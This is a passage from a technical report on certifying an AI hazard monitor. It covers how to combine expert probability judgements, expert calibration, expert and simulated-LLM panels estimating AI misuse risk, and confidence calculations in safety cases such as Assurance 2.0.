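$$F(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}F_i(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F^{-1}(\alpha)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}F_i^{-1}(\alpha)$$

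where F_i(x) is expert i's probability that R is at most x. Logarithmic pooling, a third approach, takes the geometric mean of the experts' probability densities and rescales it. To use Cooke's weights, the analyst would replace the equal shares with the experts' own.

| Rule | Median of R | 95th percentile | Probability that R is above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 3.8 | 51 | 27% |
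| Average the quantiles of R | 7.8 | 38 | 39% |
| Average the quantiles of the logarithm of R | 5.2 | 18 | 19% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 2.7 | 6.6 | 0.8% |

If the tested miss rate were 1 in 10,000, a ratio above 10 would put the miss rate in fog above the limit of 1 in 1,000. Given the same four opinions, a certifier who wanted 95% confidence that the monitor met the limit in fog would reject it under the first three rules and approve it under the last.

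Logarithmic pooling gives such a low figure because the camera engineer's narrow distribution dominates the result. Williams and colleagues warn that if one expert gives a value zero probability, this rule makes it zero for the whole group. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for eliciting priors, offers logarithmic pooling but first measures how well the experts agree. An analyst should stop at that check here, because the camera engineer and the accident investigator hardly agree on any value.

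Statisticians disagree about the other rules. Taylor and Meng (2023) explain in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* that averaging probabilities always gives a wider spread than averaging quantiles. The spread from averaging probabilities is too wide when every expert is well calibrated, while the spread from averaging quantiles can be too narrow when the experts are overconfident. Taylor and Meng recommend using past data to decide, but a certifier of a new system seldom has any.

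*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows that averaging quantiles also keeps the shape of the curve when the experts' distributions belong to one family and differ only in position and width. Averaging the quantiles of the logarithm therefore gives another lognormal curve. This curve hides the experts' disagreement and gives a ratio above 50 a probability of about 0.1%, compared with 5% when the analyst averages probabilities.

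For a safety claim, averaging probabilities is usually the better default. It keeps a minority's warning in the result, and it gives the same answer whether the experts think in ratios or logarithms. It isn't always the most cautious rule, as the 39% in the table shows. Averaging also shows which expert affects the result most. The accident investigator accounts for 19 of the 27 percentage points, so the certifier should find out why that expert is so worried.

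In a SHELF workshop, the group would discuss this before anyone combined the numbers. The investigator might describe a similar camera whose lens misted over, which the camera engineer had not considered. The engineer might reply that this monitor has a heated lens, though nobody has tested the heater for a whole winter. The group might then agree that an impartial observer would give a 25% probability that R is below 3, 45% that it is below 5 and 20% that it is above 12. A lognormal distribution with a median of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 0.91 on the logarithmic scale matches all three to within a percentage point. It gives a 26% probability that R is above 10 and a 95th percentile of 25, compared with 27% and 51 from averaging probabilities. The group's reasons for its judgement are also now on record.

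### What experts can sensibly be asked about an AI system

Camera engineers and site managers can answer the fog question because they know something about how fog affects images and how foggy the site gets. It is much harder to judge the probability that the neural network fails less than once in 10,000 demands, because nobody has direct experience of such a rate. Organisers can often replace that question with smaller ones, such as what share of hazards occur in fog, how often a lens mists over, or how much the miss rate changed after earlier rounds of retraining. Experts who find probabilities awkward may prefer to estimate a count, such as how many of 1,000 hazards in fog the monitor would miss.

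If a quantity depends on an uncertain condition, the experts can judge each possibility separately. They might estimate R once assuming the lens stays clear and again assuming it mists over, and also estimate how likely each condition is. SHELF now includes an extension method for judging one quantity conditional on another. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used conditional questions about AI misuse, asking security experts how likely criminals would be to succeed with malware if an AI model could solve tasks of a given difficulty.

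Breaking a question into parts increases the work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a single model of a ransomware attack required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, and the process took weeks or months. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, also report a lack of people who know both AI and the field in which it could cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data. If nobody has run a comparable monitor in fog, a careful procedure will record the experts' ignorance, ideally as a very wide distribution, but cannot reduce it.

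### Why known-answer questions are hard to write

Good seed questions closely resemble the real question, have answers the experts cannot know, and are numerous enough to tell experts apart. Such questions can be written in an established field. Scientists regularly monitor the Great Barrier Reef, so Hemming and colleagues could ask 14 questions about future events there and check the answers soon afterwards. Williams and colleagues note that questions about the future are better than questions about the past. They also note that questions from the experts' own field are better than questions from a neighbouring one, but harder to write.

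A new AI monitor has no such history. The developer's engineers already know how earlier versions performed, and anyone can look up public benchmark results. Questions about an older kind of detector would test knowledge that may not apply to a neural network. Ten questions about the same monitor in ten kinds of bad weather are unlikely to be independent, because one unexpected weakness could affect all ten answers.

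The analyst may not know the true answers precisely, because estimating a miss rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 misses, or a million hazards if the rate is 1 in 10,000. The developer could instead ask about conditions in which misses are common, such as heavily blurred images, and keep the results secret until the experts have answered. This would test whether they understand how poor visibility affects the monitor, but someone who predicts a 5% miss rate well may still be overconfident about a rate of 1 in 10,000. With only a few questions, weighting the experts equally is easier to defend than using precise weights that depend on one or two lucky answers.

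## How accurate are the probabilities that experts give?

The panel gave a probability of about 26% that the hazard monitor would miss more than ten times as many hazards in fog as in the test. Nobody can check that judgement until the monitor has run in fog, and the certifier may have to decide before then. Researchers therefore test experts on other questions from their field, whose answers the researchers already know or soon will.

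### How experts do on known-answer questions

The largest record of this kind comes from Cooke's Classical Model, which weights experts by their answers to such questions. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) examined 33 applications of the model from 2006 to March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the record to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 questions. About three-quarters of the experts had a calibration score below 0.05, which a well-calibrated expert would get about one time in 20.

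That calculation treats the questions in each study as independent. Calleo reanalysed 45 published studies with 453 experts, of whom 75% scored below 0.05 by the usual method. If each set of questions were equivalent to only half as many independent questions, the share would fall to about 53%, partly because a test with fewer questions identifies fewer poor experts. Dependence between questions could therefore explain some of the low scores, but most would remain.

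Some experts do much better than others. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that the best expert's calibration score fell below 0.05 in only seven of the 33 studies. To test whether luck could explain such differences, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the members of each panel, 1,000 times. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have been among the top 5% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. This happened in 20. Luck might still account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

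A certifier who picks one expert by reputation will probably get someone who is poorly calibrated. Testing candidates on questions with known answers can help find a better-calibrated expert, if the analyst can write enough of these questions.

### Does weighting experts by their scores help?

Judging performance weights on the same questions that the analyst used to set them would be unfair. Cross-validation avoids this by holding some questions back. With ten questions, the analyst sets the weights from eight and scores the experts' combined distribution on the other two. The analyst repeats this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight and averages the results.

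Cooke and colleagues compared performance weights with equal weights in this way. Performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of this result would be less than 1 in 5 million. In the earlier analysis, performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies.

The score in these comparisons is calibration multiplied by information, and performance weights scored higher because of their information. On the held-back questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights and an expected 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated source. They gave about twice as much information in the 33 studies, which roughly corresponds to ranges half as wide. This trade-off suits a scientist whose range would otherwise be too wide to use. It suits a certifier less, because a range that is too wide may delay a good monitor,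 while one that is too narrow may lead to a bad one being approved.

The comparison itself is also open to doubt. Two held-back questions reveal little about calibration, because the calibration score is still 0.19 when only one of the two true values falls inside the 90% range. Earlier researchers who left out one question at a time got mixed results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant, and Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but not in a set of 40. Colson and Cooke reply that this method is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly gives that expert more weight in predicting the answer to that same question.

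The experts' weights can also depend heavily on which questions are used to set them. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 questions, which gave 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received weight under at least one of these choices, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general, but not the particular weights a study ends up with.

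When questions are dependent, the same unusual event may affect both the held-back questions and the rest, so an expert who happened to guess that event well will score highly on both sets. Calleo's correction makes the calibration score more trustworthy, but in simulations it did not improve predictions of new quantities and sometimes made them slightly worse. The uncorrected score is too low for every expert, but it still reduces weight most for the experts who should have less.

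The same data show more clearly how to average experts' judgements. When analysts averaged the experts' quantiles, the combined distribution failed the 5% calibration test in 18 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues explain why with two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging their quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range, though both consider it very unlikely. This supports averaging the experts' probabilities, rather than their quantiles, for the monitor's miss rate in fog.

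Asking experts for full distributions helps even when the certifier wants only a best estimate. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 570 questions, averaging the medians typically gave an error 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions with equal weights and taking the median.

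None of this evidence tests the high confidence levels that certifiers ask for. An expert would have to make 59 correct statements in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that their "95% sure" statements are right at least 95% of the time (using the calculation for a test without failures). Each of the 33 studies had only seven to 17 questions.

### Twelve experts and one safety function

The 2007 experiment by Bloomfield and colleagues is closer to certification. All 12 experts were familiar with safety-rated systems, and some had spent many years developing or assessing them. They heard a 20-minute presentation about a system from a European nuclear research project, then judged how likely one of its safety functions was to fail on demand. They judged it again after each asking for extra information, a third time after seeing all the information the others had received, and a fourth time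 after a discussion.

Apart from three strong doubters, the experts were about 90% confident in SIL 2 or better, yet their mean failure probability was 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1. Both figures can hold if the experts believed the function might be much worse than SIL 2. Suppose the 90% corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.003, near the middle of the SIL 2 band. The failure probability in the other 10% must then average about 0.07 to bring the mean up to 0.01. Nearly three-quarters of the expected failures therefore come from the 10% chance that the function is worse than SIL 2. An assessor who records only "90% confident in SIL 2" leaves out how bad the experts think the function could be in that case, which contributes most to the risk.

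The three doubters would affect an average even more. If each of them had put the failure probability at 1 in 10, the mean across all 12 experts would be about 0.03, three times the figure for the other nine. Nobody knows the function's true failure probability, so the experiment cannot show how accurate either group was. It is evidence of how far qualified assessors can disagree after seeing the same information.

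### Experts on the risks of AI misuse

Researchers have begun to use expert panels to estimate the harm that AI systems could do. In March 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* described a pilot study of whether a criminal group could develop and deploy malware with a language model's help. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The organisers showed security experts five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking-contest problems. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest the model could solve.

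The experts estimated a 30% to 35% chance of success with the language models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Much of the uncertainty came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model this capable would help them greatly. The other thought that contest problems are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected difficulties.

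The sample was very small. Of 20 people invited, seven answered every question, and the organisers excluded two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each task. One expert changed their answer for the easiest task from 75% to 30% after the discussion. The expert gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the discussion cleared up a mistake or only led the expert to conform.

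*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025) describes a longer exercise. The organisers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change the risk from one kind of ransomware attack. They gave two rounds of estimates under the IDEA protocol and disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities.

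The organisers could not compare the answers with the true values, so they checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation suggests that an expert ignores disagreement when deciding how sure to be. An expert with a high correlation may still be inaccurate, since the whole group may be far from the true value.

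Neither study could validate the step from a benchmark score to real harm. No data show how often attackers succeed with a model that can solve a given task, and neither study scored its experts on questions with known answers. The December study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Both studies favour controlled trials that compare people's success with and without AI, although these are expensive and cannot test models that do not exist yet. The hazard monitor is easier to check, because the developer can test it on staged hazards in fog. A certifier could therefore accept the panel's estimate provisionally and require those tests before extending the approval to foggy sites.

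### Language models in place of experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried simulating them. *Scalable Delphi*, first released in February 2026, has a language model play several experts, such as a malware analyst or a threat intelligence analyst, through the rounds of a Delphi study.

To test accuracy, the researchers used the published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one result at a time and asked a simulated panel of five to estimate it from the remaining results and from descriptions of the agents and tasks. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. Using the other agents' average success rate as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

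This accuracy depended on the panels seeing the names of the agents and the benchmark. When the researchers removed those names, the correlation became negative on two of the three benchmarks. The panels had apparently relied on information about prominent AI systems from the language models' training. A new hazard monitor has no established reputation, so these results provide little evidence of how well a simulated panel would judge it.

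The ranges were much less reliable than the central estimates. Depending on the benchmark, the panel members' plausible ranges contained the true rate in 39% to 80% of cases. The researchers did not ask for a particular confidence level, so these figures do not measure calibration directly.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked language models for confidence intervals. Its FermiEval benchmark consists of rough estimation problems, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers to the nearest power of ten. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made little difference to GPT-4o mini, whose intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% and 64% when it was asked for 99%. The tests used small models that are now old, so the 65% figure may not apply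 to current ones.

Epstein and colleagues corrected the intervals with a method called conformal prediction. The analyst asks the model questions with known answers, measures how far each correct answer lies outside the stated interval, and then widens every new interval by a margin that would have been enough for 99% of those questions. This restored coverage to about 99%, but the method needs at least 99 questions with known answers (19 for 95% coverage), and they must resemble the new question. A certifier who lacks good questions for human experts will also lack them for language models.

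Simulated panels sometimes agree closely with human ones. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1 differed from one of the human groups by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. In the ransomware study, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. Nobody has validated the human answers, so comparing the models' answers with them doesn't show whether the models are accurate.

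When one language model plays five experts, its five estimates are not independent. In the replication of the ransomware study in *Scalable Delphi*, estimates from different roles in the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same role in different models differed by 4.8. After feedback from the rest of the panel, these gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Close final agreement is therefore poor evidence that the estimate is right. An assessor who uses a simulated panel should compare several models and keep the first-round answers.

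For now, language models may be more useful for testing the questions than for answering them. In the ransomware replication, most of the simulated experts greatly underestimated the size of a ransom payment. Their written reasons showed that they had multiplied the payment by the chance that a victim pays, although the question concerned only victims who do pay. Rewording the question removed most of the discrepancy. An organiser could find such ambiguities this way before taking up a human panel's time.

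### When experts are wrong in the same direction

Averaging experts' estimates reduces their errors only if some guess too high and others too low. But different groups of forecasters can err in the same direction. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) how AI would advance. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

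This comparison has limited relevance to the hazard monitor. The forecasts concerned how quickly a whole field would advance, whereas the monitor is a fixed program whose miss rate does not fall when other systems improve. Experts who underestimated AI's general progress have not necessarily underestimated this monitor's reliability, so raising their estimates to compensate would be a mistake. The comparison is more relevant to the cybersecurity studies, which asked about the effects of future models.

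It does show that a large panel can share an error, which no method of averaging would remove. It also raises a doubt about choosing experts by their past scores, because good results on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Colson and Cooke cited superforecasters' earlier success as support for performance weighting, but superforecasters did worse than AI experts on questions about AI.

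### Belief and plausibility instead of one probability

A single probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes stating ignorance separately. For example, someone may have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, because one of the six sides certainly has a star. The "Plausibility" is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might have stars too. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

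An expert can express the same distinction with three numbers that add up to one: the evidence for a claim, the evidence against it and the remaining ignorance. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is one minus the second. The table gives these numbers for the die and for two invented experts who judge whether the monitor meets its target in fog. The last column is the evidence for the claim divided by the total evidence for and against it.

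| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Single probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die shows a star | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert with fog tests | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Expert without fog tests | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 19% | 99% | 95% |

Both experts would give a probability of 95%, but only one has much evidence for it. Lohn is mainly concerned with catastrophic AI risk, where there is little evidence of any kind, and accepts in the brief that probability works well for risks with plenty of data. The monitor combines both situations, with 3,000 test results in ordinary conditions and none in fog.

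A certifier still has to approve or reject the monitor, and so needs a threshold. If the threshold is 95%, a Belief of at least 95% justifies approval, and a Plausibility below 95% justifies rejection. If Belief is below 95% but Plausibility is not, as with the expert who has no fog tests, the certifier has reason to gather more evidence. This is close to conservative Bayesian inference, where the certifier also approves a system only if it passes on the least favourable reading of the evidence.

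Cooke and colleagues prefer to express uncertainty as subjective probability rather than "imprecision". One advantage is that researchers can check probabilities against outcomes. A Belief of 19% with a Plausibility of 99% is compatible with almost any result, so it is much harder to disprove.

Bloomfield and colleagues offer a way to turn incomplete beliefs into one probability that a certifier can compare with a limit. Suppose an expert has a doubt x that the failure probability is at most y, and cannot say how bad the system might be otherwise. In the worst case it would then fail every time, so the chance of failure on the next demand is at most

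$$x+y-xy$$

An expert who is 99% sure that the monitor misses at most 1 hazard in 10,000 can therefore guarantee only that the chance of missing the next hazard is at most about 1%, which is ten times the limit of 1 in 1,000. To meet that limit, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure. To show with 95% confidence that they are right at least 99.91% of the time, the expert would need to make about 3,300 such claims in a row and be correct every time. For a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000, the expert would have to be more than 99.999% sure. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever claim that much confidence, or that others would believe them if they did.

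## How can test results and expert judgement be combined in a safety case?

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. For the hazard monitor, the main evidence is the test, but the 95% bound depends on assumptions that can't be checked by counting misses. People who know the site and the test have to judge how likely those assumptions are to hold, ideally through structured elicitation. The assessor then has to combine their judgement with the statistics.

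### How assumption doubt limits the value of testing

Assumption doubt is the probability that an assumption behind a safety claim is wrong. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, combine it with statistical doubt. Let α be the probability that the claim is false even if the assumptions hold, and p the assumption doubt. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever an assumption is wrong, the total doubt is at most

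$$\alpha(1-p)+p$$

Here α is a probability about this particular monitor, so it has to come from a Bayesian calculation. With a uniform prior, α is about 1% after 4,603 hazards without a miss. If the experts put the doubt about the assumptions at 5%, the total doubt is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.05, or about 6%. Confidence falls from 99% to 94%, so the monitor no longer reaches 95%. More than five times as much of the doubt comes from the assumptions as from the statistics.

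| Assumption doubt | Confidence after 3,000 clean hazards | After 4,603 | Clean hazards needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 99.0% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 94.1% | 98.0% | about 3,200 |
| 3% | 92.2% | 96.0% | about 3,900 |
| 5% | 90.3% | 94.1% | no number is enough |

An expert's doubt can easily reach 5%. They might see a 2% chance that the mix of hazards is wrong, a 2% chance that hazards from the same recording are too alike, and a 1% chance that labelling errors hid some misses. The chance that at least one of these is true is at most their sum.

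The formula treats p as fixed, although a very long clean record could make an assessor suspect that the test was too easy. It also assumes, pessimistically, that the monitor misses its target whenever an assumption fails. If the experts judge that the monitor would have an even chance of meeting the target even then, confidence after 4,603 hazards rises to 96.6%. They need separate evidence for that judgement, such as good results in difficult conditions.

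### How sure an expert has to be

Some engineers argue for a stricter claim than they need. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, they build a case for 1 in 10,000 and then treat the weaker claim as practically certain. Bloomfield and colleagues have seen this reasoning in real safety cases, and their worst-case rule shows when it works.

The rule puts all of the expert's confidence, 1 − x, exactly at the believed limit y, and all of the doubt, x, on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

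$$(1-x)\cdot y + x\cdot 1 = x+y-xy$$

A belief in 1 in 10,000 therefore supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 only if the expert is 99.91% sure, and believing in something even better hardly helps:

| What the expert believes about the failure probability | Confidence needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| At most 1 in 2,000 | 99.95% |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 99.91% |
| Zero | 99.90% |

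The expert's doubt can't exceed the limit on the chance of failure. SIL 2 allows a 1 in 100 chance, so the expert needs at least 99% confidence, and SIL 4 requires at least 99.99%. In the studies that asked experts questions with known answers, most were poorly calibrated even when they gave 90% ranges. Judgement alone can therefore support only fairly lax limits, unless the expert can also say how bad the system might be if their belief is wrong.

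Bloomfield and colleagues mention an expert who is certain of not being wrong by more than a factor of 100, though they warn that this is harder to defend. The worst possible miss rate would then be 1 in 100, so 91% confidence in a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would be enough. A test can help justify such a limit. Detecting a single hazard rules out a monitor that always fails, and detecting 3,000 in a row practically rules out one that misses 1 in 100, at least in the conditions tested. Conservative Bayesian inference does this kind of updating formally.

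An assessor can ask the same question about assumption doubt. In case A, with a uniform prior, the chance of missing the next hazard is 1 in 3,002 if the test was sound. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it was not, and nobody knows how often the monitor would then miss. In the worst case, the chance of a miss rises to about 5%, 50 times the limit. But if the experts can show that the monitor would miss at most 5 in 1,000 hazards even if the test used the wrong mix of hazards, the chance is at most about 0.57 in 1,000. Showing that limit on the miss rate helps far more here than reducing the doubt from 5% to 4%.

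### Two arguments for one claim

A second argument that rests on different assumptions can reduce assumption doubt, whereas more testing of the same kind does not. Safety engineers call the combination a two-legged argument. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, one leg of the case for the protection software concerned the quality of the development process, and the other was a direct evaluation of the finished software. For the hazard monitor, the developer might add an analysis of the design, covering what the camera can resolve at each distance and how the monitor responds to a blocked lens.

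Let r be the probability that the assumptions behind both arguments are wrong. If the two arguments are equally strong, and the assessor gives no extra credit when both are sound, Bloomfield and Littlewood's bound on the total doubt becomes

$$\alpha(1-r)+r$$

The table applies this to their example, where α and p are both 10%, and to the hazard monitor, where α is 1% and p is 5%.

| If one set of assumptions is wrong, the other is | Bloomfield and Littlewood's example | Hazard monitor |
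|---|---|---|
| Always wrong too | 81.0% | 94.1% |
| Wrong half the time | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| No more likely to be wrong than before | 89.1% | 98.8% |
| Never wrong | 90.0% | 99.0% |

The first row shows the result from a single argument. Shared assumptions can therefore cancel the whole benefit of a design analysis, however carefully engineers do it.

Bloomfield and Littlewood think it unreasonable to treat the assumptions as independent. If a team discovers that its test did not match real use, it should also wonder whether it misunderstood the requirements. The monitor's testers and designers may have worked from the same list of conditions, and if that list leaves out fog, both arguments fail. Even widely separated groups can share errors. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study which found that, for more than a century, physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements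 of physical constants, such as the speed of light, even though they checked one another's work.

The developer can choose arguments with different weaknesses. For example, the monitor could run at the customer's site without controlling the machine, while a pressure mat records the hazards. This trial doesn't depend on anybody's list of conditions. Collecting thousands of hazards would take a very long time, but even a short trial could reveal that the test had the wrong mix of conditions.

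Combining two different kinds of argument can give more confidence than either gives alone. Bloomfield and Littlewood pair a statistical test with a mathematical proof that the software matches its specification. The proof establishes that there are no faults, provided that the specification is right. If α is 10% and each argument has a 10% chance of resting on a wrong assumption, the test gives 81% confidence, the proof 90% and the pair 98.1%. The figure for the pair requires the two assumptions to be independent. If one being wrong means the other has a 50% chance of being wrong, the figure falls to 94.5%.

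This pairing is seldom possible for an AI monitor, because nobody has a formal specification of what a person looks like in a camera image. It is also fragile, because a single miss, as in case B, would refute a proof that the software has no faults and leave only the test to support the claim.

### Assurance 2.0

A full safety case has many claims, each supported by other claims or by evidence. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a method for building and assessing such a case. Assessors first check that each claim follows logically from those beneath it. They also look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim or a step might be wrong, and judge whether any remaining risks are negligible. The aim is to examine the argument so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. Assessors can also estimate probabilities, but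 these do not replace the logical check.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, December 2025) revised how the method calculates confidence. The earlier rules either multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims or added up the doubts. Both made confidence fall at every step up the argument, however good the argument was, and Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either for general use. The new rules depend on how the supporting claims relate to each other. The last column of the table shows the result for two claims with 95% and 90% confidence.

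| How the supporting claims relate | Confidence in the main claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The main claim requires both | At least 1 minus the sum of the doubts | At least 85% |
| It requires both, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 85.5% |
| Each supports the whole claim | At least the higher confidence | At least 95% |
| Each supports the whole claim, and they are independent | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.5% |
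| Each covers a separate part of the claim | Weighted average | 92.5% with equal weights |

The two "at least" rules are Fréchet bounds, which hold however the claims depend on each other, so they are safer when nobody can justify assuming independence. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a program should contain no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence that it contains none, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, together they give 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by the confidence that the methods are diverse and adequate. If that is only 90%, the result is just under 90%, which is less than testing gave alone. When the doubt is only about independence, an assessor should use the bound of at least 95% instead.

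The weighted average is the easiest rule to misuse. In another example, three parts of a hazard argument carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in them is 90%, 95% and 80%, which gives an average of 90.5%. This is a sensible probability if only one of the three situations will arise, such as when asking whether the monitor will detect the next hazard. The probability that the system can deal with all three could be as low as 65%.

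### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, another way of carrying confidence through an argument, keeps ignorance separate from evidence, much as Lohn's Belief and Plausibility do. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply it to a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In a test the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With r successes and s failures, the method assigns

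$$\text{belief}=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\quad \text{disbelief}=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\quad \text{uncertainty}=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The results are 0.9558 for belief, 0.0434 for disbelief and 0.0008 for uncertainty, which add up to one. The uncertainty is tiny because it depends only on the number of cones, so it would be just as small if every picture came from the same sunny afternoon. Herd and Heinemann therefore use judgement to add uncertainty for doubts about the dataset's quality. If an assessor moved 5% of the belief and disbelief into uncertainty, the figures would become 0.908, 0.041 and 0.051. Judgement would then account for nearly all the uncertainty, as it did for most of the doubt about the hazard monitor.

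These figures describe how often the network detects a cone, not how likely it is to meet a target. For the hazard monitor in case A, the belief is 0.9993 whether the limit is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The certifier would still need to calculate the probability of meeting the target, which is possible because each set of three figures corresponds to a beta distribution.

Herd and Heinemann also update the figures while the system is running. In a driving simulation, their software examines ten video frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. Frames without violations slowly raise belief in the safety claim, while a violation immediately turns some belief into disbelief. This penalty is deliberately harsher than Bayes' theorem would justify. That makes the method useful as an alarm, but a certifier can no longer treat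 the result as a probability and compare it with a 95% threshold. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, an assumption they hope to relax.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider subjective logic a poor fit for Assurance 2.0. In their view, using it means judging whether an argument is sound, weighing the objections and measuring the argument's strength all at once. They prefer to settle the logic and the objections first, then use ordinary probability to measure the remaining doubt.

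### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Many researchers have proposed ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument. In a 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of them. For nine, they found examples in which the technique gave implausible answers. Two of the other three had no worked example to replicate. A journal version followed in 2017.

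Some techniques hid a serious weakness among many strengths. Suppose a safety case gives 99% confidence that a monitor can handle each of 19 kinds of hazard, and 10% confidence that it can handle a twentieth, people lying on the floor. The average confidence is about 95%, but the probability that the monitor can handle all 20 is at most 10%.

Other results depended on how the safety case's author divided the argument. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each with 95% confidence, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. In a third example, Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the completeness of a hazard list from 85% to 0.01%, and confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

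Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their logical check would reject an argument containing a claim nobody believes before anyone calculated a probability. They also multiply by the confidence in the hazard list, which would lower their result in the third example from 76.5% to 0.009%. They call the splitting example contrived, because a real argument divides naturally and smaller pieces of evidence would each justify less confidence.

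The answer about the hazard list is convincing. The answer about hidden weaknesses shows that the protection comes from people reading the argument rather than from the number, and those readers might not challenge a claim with 70% confidence. A better solution to the splitting problem is for the argument's author to fix the weights before dividing the argument, based on each part's share of the risk. Ten pieces that share the original weight then still give 72.5%.

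Graydon and Holloway's other complaint, that no proposal had good evidence that its results were accurate, is harder to answer. Most proposals came with only an illustrative example. One team had tested its technique on 31 master's students, but apparently used the same data to tune it. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its technique would make assessments more accurate. Neither study compared calculated confidence with how systems later performed. The new Assurance 2.0 rules avoid the published counterexamples, but this doesn't show that their results are calibrated either.

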